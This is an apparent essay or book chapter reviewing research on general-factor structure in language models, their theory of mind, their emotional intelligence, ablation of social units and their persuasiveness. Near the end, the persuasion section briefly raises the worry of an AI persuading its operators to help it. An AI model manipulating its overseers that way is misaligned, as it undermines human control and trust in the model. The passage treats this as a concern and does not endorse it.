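Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported the best-known early result in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took public scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591 models. The 12 tests covered arithmetic, algebra, statistics, history, medicine, law and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

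Better measurement explains part of the difference. Models do not get tired, and some of the tests had more than a thousand questions, so the scores contained very little random error. If human tests have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for this raises their average correlation to between 0.56 and 0.63, which is still below 0.73. The models' tests were also less varied than a full human battery, and none measured spatial ability, for example.

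Models also vary widely in size, and larger ones tend to do better at everything, which makes scores on different tests correlate. The number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) correlated with the general factor at 0.54. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Release dates can have the same effect. Suppose that models from 2023 average 40 percent on a programming test and 40 percent on a test of theory of mind, and models from 2025 average 80 percent on both. Within each year, the two scores are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher combines equal numbers of models from the two years, the tests will correlate at 0.8, because the older models average lower on both.

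Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated how much release dates contribute to the general factor. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five of his core benchmarks (standard tests), which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores, and for 77 percent after he removed the trend over time. Progress from year to year therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it, presumably because models of the same age still differ in size and training.

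The evidence for the "fall" in the title is much weaker. On four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92 percent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 percent among models from late 2024 onwards. But the later group had only four models, and four unrelated tests given to four models would produce a first factor of about 60 percent on average by chance. When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the first factor stayed above 90 percent.

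He also removed the general factor from the scores on the five core benchmarks and found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's above-average scores must then balance its below-average ones, which forces the remaining correlations to average roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. In one passage, he also miscounts the correlations between six benchmarks, reporting that all 28 were positive. Six benchmarks form only 15 pairs, and the figure of 28 belongs to a different set of eight.

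A larger analysis supports the basic finding. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on that factor.

Ten recent models also took a version of Raven's matrices, and the results are a reason for caution about using human tests on machines. The models generally did better on puzzles made of letters and symbols than on puzzles made of pictures. People did better on the pictures, solving 81 percent of them in earlier research, while small groups of volunteers solved only about 44 percent of the symbolic puzzles. Among people, Raven's matrices have one of the highest loadings on the general factor. Among the models, scores on the picture version correlated with average benchmark performance at only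 0.09. With ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this contrast with people may be due to chance.

### Social tests in the batteries

These general factors provide little evidence about social ability, because the tests were not chosen to measure it. Neither Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests nor Krakauer's five core benchmarks included theory of mind, emotion recognition or persuasion. Haznitrama and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks because they were widely used and more than 100 models had scores on them.

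The early study's closest thing to a social test was a set of questions on law, business ethics and philosophy. Models' scores on these questions correlated at 0.84 with their scores on a set of mathematics questions. But a person can know a lot about ethics and not notice that a friend is hurt, and the same may be true of a model.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) gave 48 models 22 sets of theory of mind questions and 16 sets on pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.68. Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than basic language ability did.

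This suggests that the two social skills have something in common besides language. But the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better at both, so size must explain part of the correlation. The researchers did not compare either skill with mathematics or programming across the 48 models, so there is no machine equivalent of Bryan and Mayer's table, which compared tests about people with tests about things.

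### Reasoning models and theory of mind

Another way to test whether two abilities are linked is to improve one and see what happens to the other. Developers now train some models, called reasoning models, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This has greatly improved their performance in mathematics and programming. If understanding people draws on the same reasoning, these models should also be better at that.

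Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared nine models on three theory of mind benchmarks. HiToM asks about beliefs inside other beliefs, up to four deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carol will look. ToMATO asks what the speakers in a conversation are thinking or feeling, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. These are the percentages of correct answers:

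| | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

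The reasoning models did slightly worse than their counterparts in every comparison on ToMATO and slightly better in every comparison on ToMBench, by at most six points on either benchmark. The differences on HiToM were larger, but some favored the reasoning models and others favored their counterparts. The researchers conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully carry over to theory of mind, and that long reasoning can even be harmful.

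The evidence of harm comes mainly from HiToM, where wrong answers tended to be long. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes clustered at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. However, Gong and colleagues limited most models to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), or about 8,000 characters of English, so in some of these cases the model may have run out of space before it answered.

Another experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. It scored only 55.8 percent without reasoning, so a moderate amount of reasoning helped. The same limit could explain why o3's score fell from 83.8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 69.3 percent at its highest, if the limit applied to the model's hidden reasoning. If it did not, o3's decline is the best evidence that too much reasoning does harm.

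The multiple-choice format may also have lowered the reasoning models' scores. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better when the researchers removed the answer options. The models' written reasoning suggests that they had been checking which option seemed to fit instead of tracking who knew what.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested four reasoning models, including Claude, and also ran Claude with its reasoning turned off. On familiar tests, such as the story of Sally and Anne, the models got nearly every answer right, with or without reasoning. These stories may appear many times in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote versions with small changes that should alter the answer.

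In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would read his own label and believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. On 14 such questions, Claude scored 71 percent with reasoning and 50 percent without. Answers that were nearly right, or that the model later corrected, could earn half marks.

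Nearly all the models failed four of the questions even with reasoning. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The models answered that Adu would look on the chest, as in the usual false-belief task. A reader who pictures the room will realise that the flower is in plain view and that Adu can see it. People make similar mistakes too, as Strachan's participants did with altered stories.

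De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of social understanding. The example of Jake's shoebox supports this, since one follow-up question was enough to produce the right answer. But the study used only 14 questions, and Claude was the only model that could be compared with and without reasoning.

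The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Reasoning helped when a short story contained a trap, and it helped with nested beliefs if the model stopped reasoning soon enough. It made little difference on broad multiple-choice tests, where most of the models already scored above 70 percent. So technical and social performance seem to depend on some of the same reasoning, as Yudkowsky argued, but a large improvement in mathematics and programming brings only a small improvement in theory of mind. None of these results suggests that a model loses much social understanding when its developers make it better at technical work.

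### Knowing what someone feels and responding well

A model can also fail a social test because of how it tends to answer. In Strachan's study, GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test, mostly because it would not commit to an answer about whether the speaker had known the crucial fact. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or had not known, GPT-4 usually chose correctly. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model did not understand social blunders.

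Nine more recent models showed a wider gap between understanding and behaviour. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave them questions about what people in various situations were feeling, what they would feel next, and whether they were in a psychological crisis. The models also took part in conversations with people who described emotional problems. The researchers compared the models' replies in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a higher number means more wins. The table gives results for five of the nine, in Chinese and English:

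| | Questions correct, Chinese | Questions correct, English | Dialogue rating, Chinese | Dialogue rating, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 54% | 825 | 949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 57% | 1,088 | 1,041 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 44% | 1,054 | 1,164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 50% | 1,252 | 1,080 |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 47% | 1,214 | 1,263 |

GPT-5 ranked second on the questions in both languages but last in Chinese dialogue and second to last in English dialogue. Excluding draws, it won 1.4 percent of its English comparisons with Kimi K2. Across the nine models, question scores and dialogue ratings correlate at about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. With so few models, the true correlations could be moderately positive or strongly negative.

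GPT-5's weakness showed in one conversation with a woman who had cooked a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband had come home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao put into words the hurt she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered advice on communication and a list of options. It may have understood why she was upset, since it was good at questions about why people feel as they do, but its training had apparently taught it to solve problems. In English, however, it had the second-highest rating for helping people manage their emotions.

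Lv and colleagues conclude that emotional skills do not rise uniformly with general intelligence or model size. Their results support the narrower claim that being good at recognising and reasoning about emotions does not guarantee being good at comforting people. They compared social skills only with one another, not with mathematics or engineering. All nine models also did poorly at recognising hidden emotions, and none got more than 39 percent of those questions right in English.

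In a newer study, models did better than ordinary people on average. For *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 137 questions about social situations in China, each with three responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counted only if the whole ranking was right, which would happen one time in six by guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 75 percent, while fourteen Chinese adults who had attended university averaged 70 percent.

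The models did worst on communication, especially multi-turn conversations and body language. The human participants also found communication hardest. As with the Eyes Test, the right answers are only the ones a panel agreed on. Ranking three replies is also much easier than thinking of a good one while someone waits. Still, models strong at programming and mathematics clearly contain a lot of knowledge about how people should treat one another.

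### Disabling the parts that respond to beliefs

In ablation, researchers deliberately damage a language model to see what abilities it loses, something that would be unethical to do to a person. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried this on 20 openly available models, using a method that neuroscientists had developed to find brain areas involved in theory of mind.

The researchers began with pairs of stories that differed in whether they involved someone's mind. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In the matching story, a transit agency changes a bus route's departure time, but old printed schedules are still in circulation. The false-belief and false-photograph tasks differ in the same way. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit in the network just before the model answered and picked out the units that responded most differently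 to the two kinds of story. They then set the activity of those units, at most 1 percent of the total, to zero. As a control, they disabled the same number of units whose activity had not differed between the two kinds.

Disabling the chosen units made the models worse at both theory of mind and pragmatics, but the effect specific to those units was small. On average, disabling them was roughly equivalent to a fall from 60 to 54 percent correct on the theory of mind tests, and disabling the control units was equivalent to a fall to about 55 percent. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from damaging the network at all. The researchers chose the units in eight different ways, and only the units chosen using false beliefs or economic games clearly did more harm than their controls when disabled.

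The models did not become reliably worse at basic language tests, such as recognising grammatical sentences. But when the researchers compared the losses directly, they could not rule out that basic language had suffered as much as pragmatics, so the results do not establish a dissociation. Plaut's damaged reading network showed that even a clear difference would not prove that the units formed a separate social module.

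The damage also made the models worse at a nonsocial skill called entity tracking, which means keeping track of things as they change, such as what each of several boxes contains after someone moves the contents around. This loss was similar in size to the loss in theory of mind. The damage did not have the same consistent effect on analogical reasoning. The result resembles that of patients with damage to the left temporoparietal junction, who had trouble with out-of-date photographs as well as false beliefs. To predict where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to keep track of where they were and where they are now. Engineers also need this skill, for example when checking an old wiring diagram.

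Developers who removed a model's theory of mind in this way might therefore make it worse at technical work. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test the damaged models on mathematics, programming or physics, so the size of the effect is unknown. The damaged models also kept most of their social ability. Developers would have to remove far more than these units to make a model ignorant of people, and would probably damage its other abilities more as a result.

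Developers can try to keep social reasoning in one place from the start, instead of searching a finished network for social units. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, describes a language model divided into four modules inspired by networks in the human brain, one of which specialises in social reasoning. Removing a module made the model significantly worse at tests in that module's area.

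This is probably the closest anyone has come to building something like Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, but it is still far from one. The researchers made the modules from a model already trained on human text. The other three modules may have kept much of what the model learned about people, and a lower score on social tests does not show that they lost it.

### Persuasion

A model's answers to questions about imaginary people are weak evidence of whether it can influence real people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured influence directly in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

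This is much stronger evidence of social influence than any multiple-choice score, because it measures what people did and the human opponents were experts. It does not show that the systems understood their listeners better than the experts did. A debater can win by knowing more, and language models have an enormous store of facts and arguments, which may make up for a poorer sense of their listeners. For someone worried about an AI persuading its operators to help it, how often it succeeds matters more than why it succeeds.

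Today's most advanced language models write software, solve very hard mathematical problems and know how to behave in most social situations, and AI systems have now beaten experts at persuasion. Nobody had to design a separate system for dealing with people. These results do not support the hope that a brilliant technical system might be a mediocre persuader. The human research had offered some reason for that hope, because intelligence barely predicted people's success at selling or lying.

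But language models could acquire both abilities from their training, because they learned from many kinds of human writing. Developers also directly reward many models for producing replies that people prefer. Technical and social strength could therefore appear together in these models even if neither depended on the other.

Comparing more models that all learned from human writing will not settle whether technical ability depends on social ability or the reverse. Researchers cannot tell from a correlation across such models what a model trained without that writing would be like. In a better experiment, they would train two networks of the same size on the same technical material, give only one of them novels, conversations and arguments as well, and then compare how well each can engineer and persuade.

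Some AI systems already learn without human text. A chess program that trains only by playing against itself, for example, cannot persuade anyone, but it also cannot design a pump.
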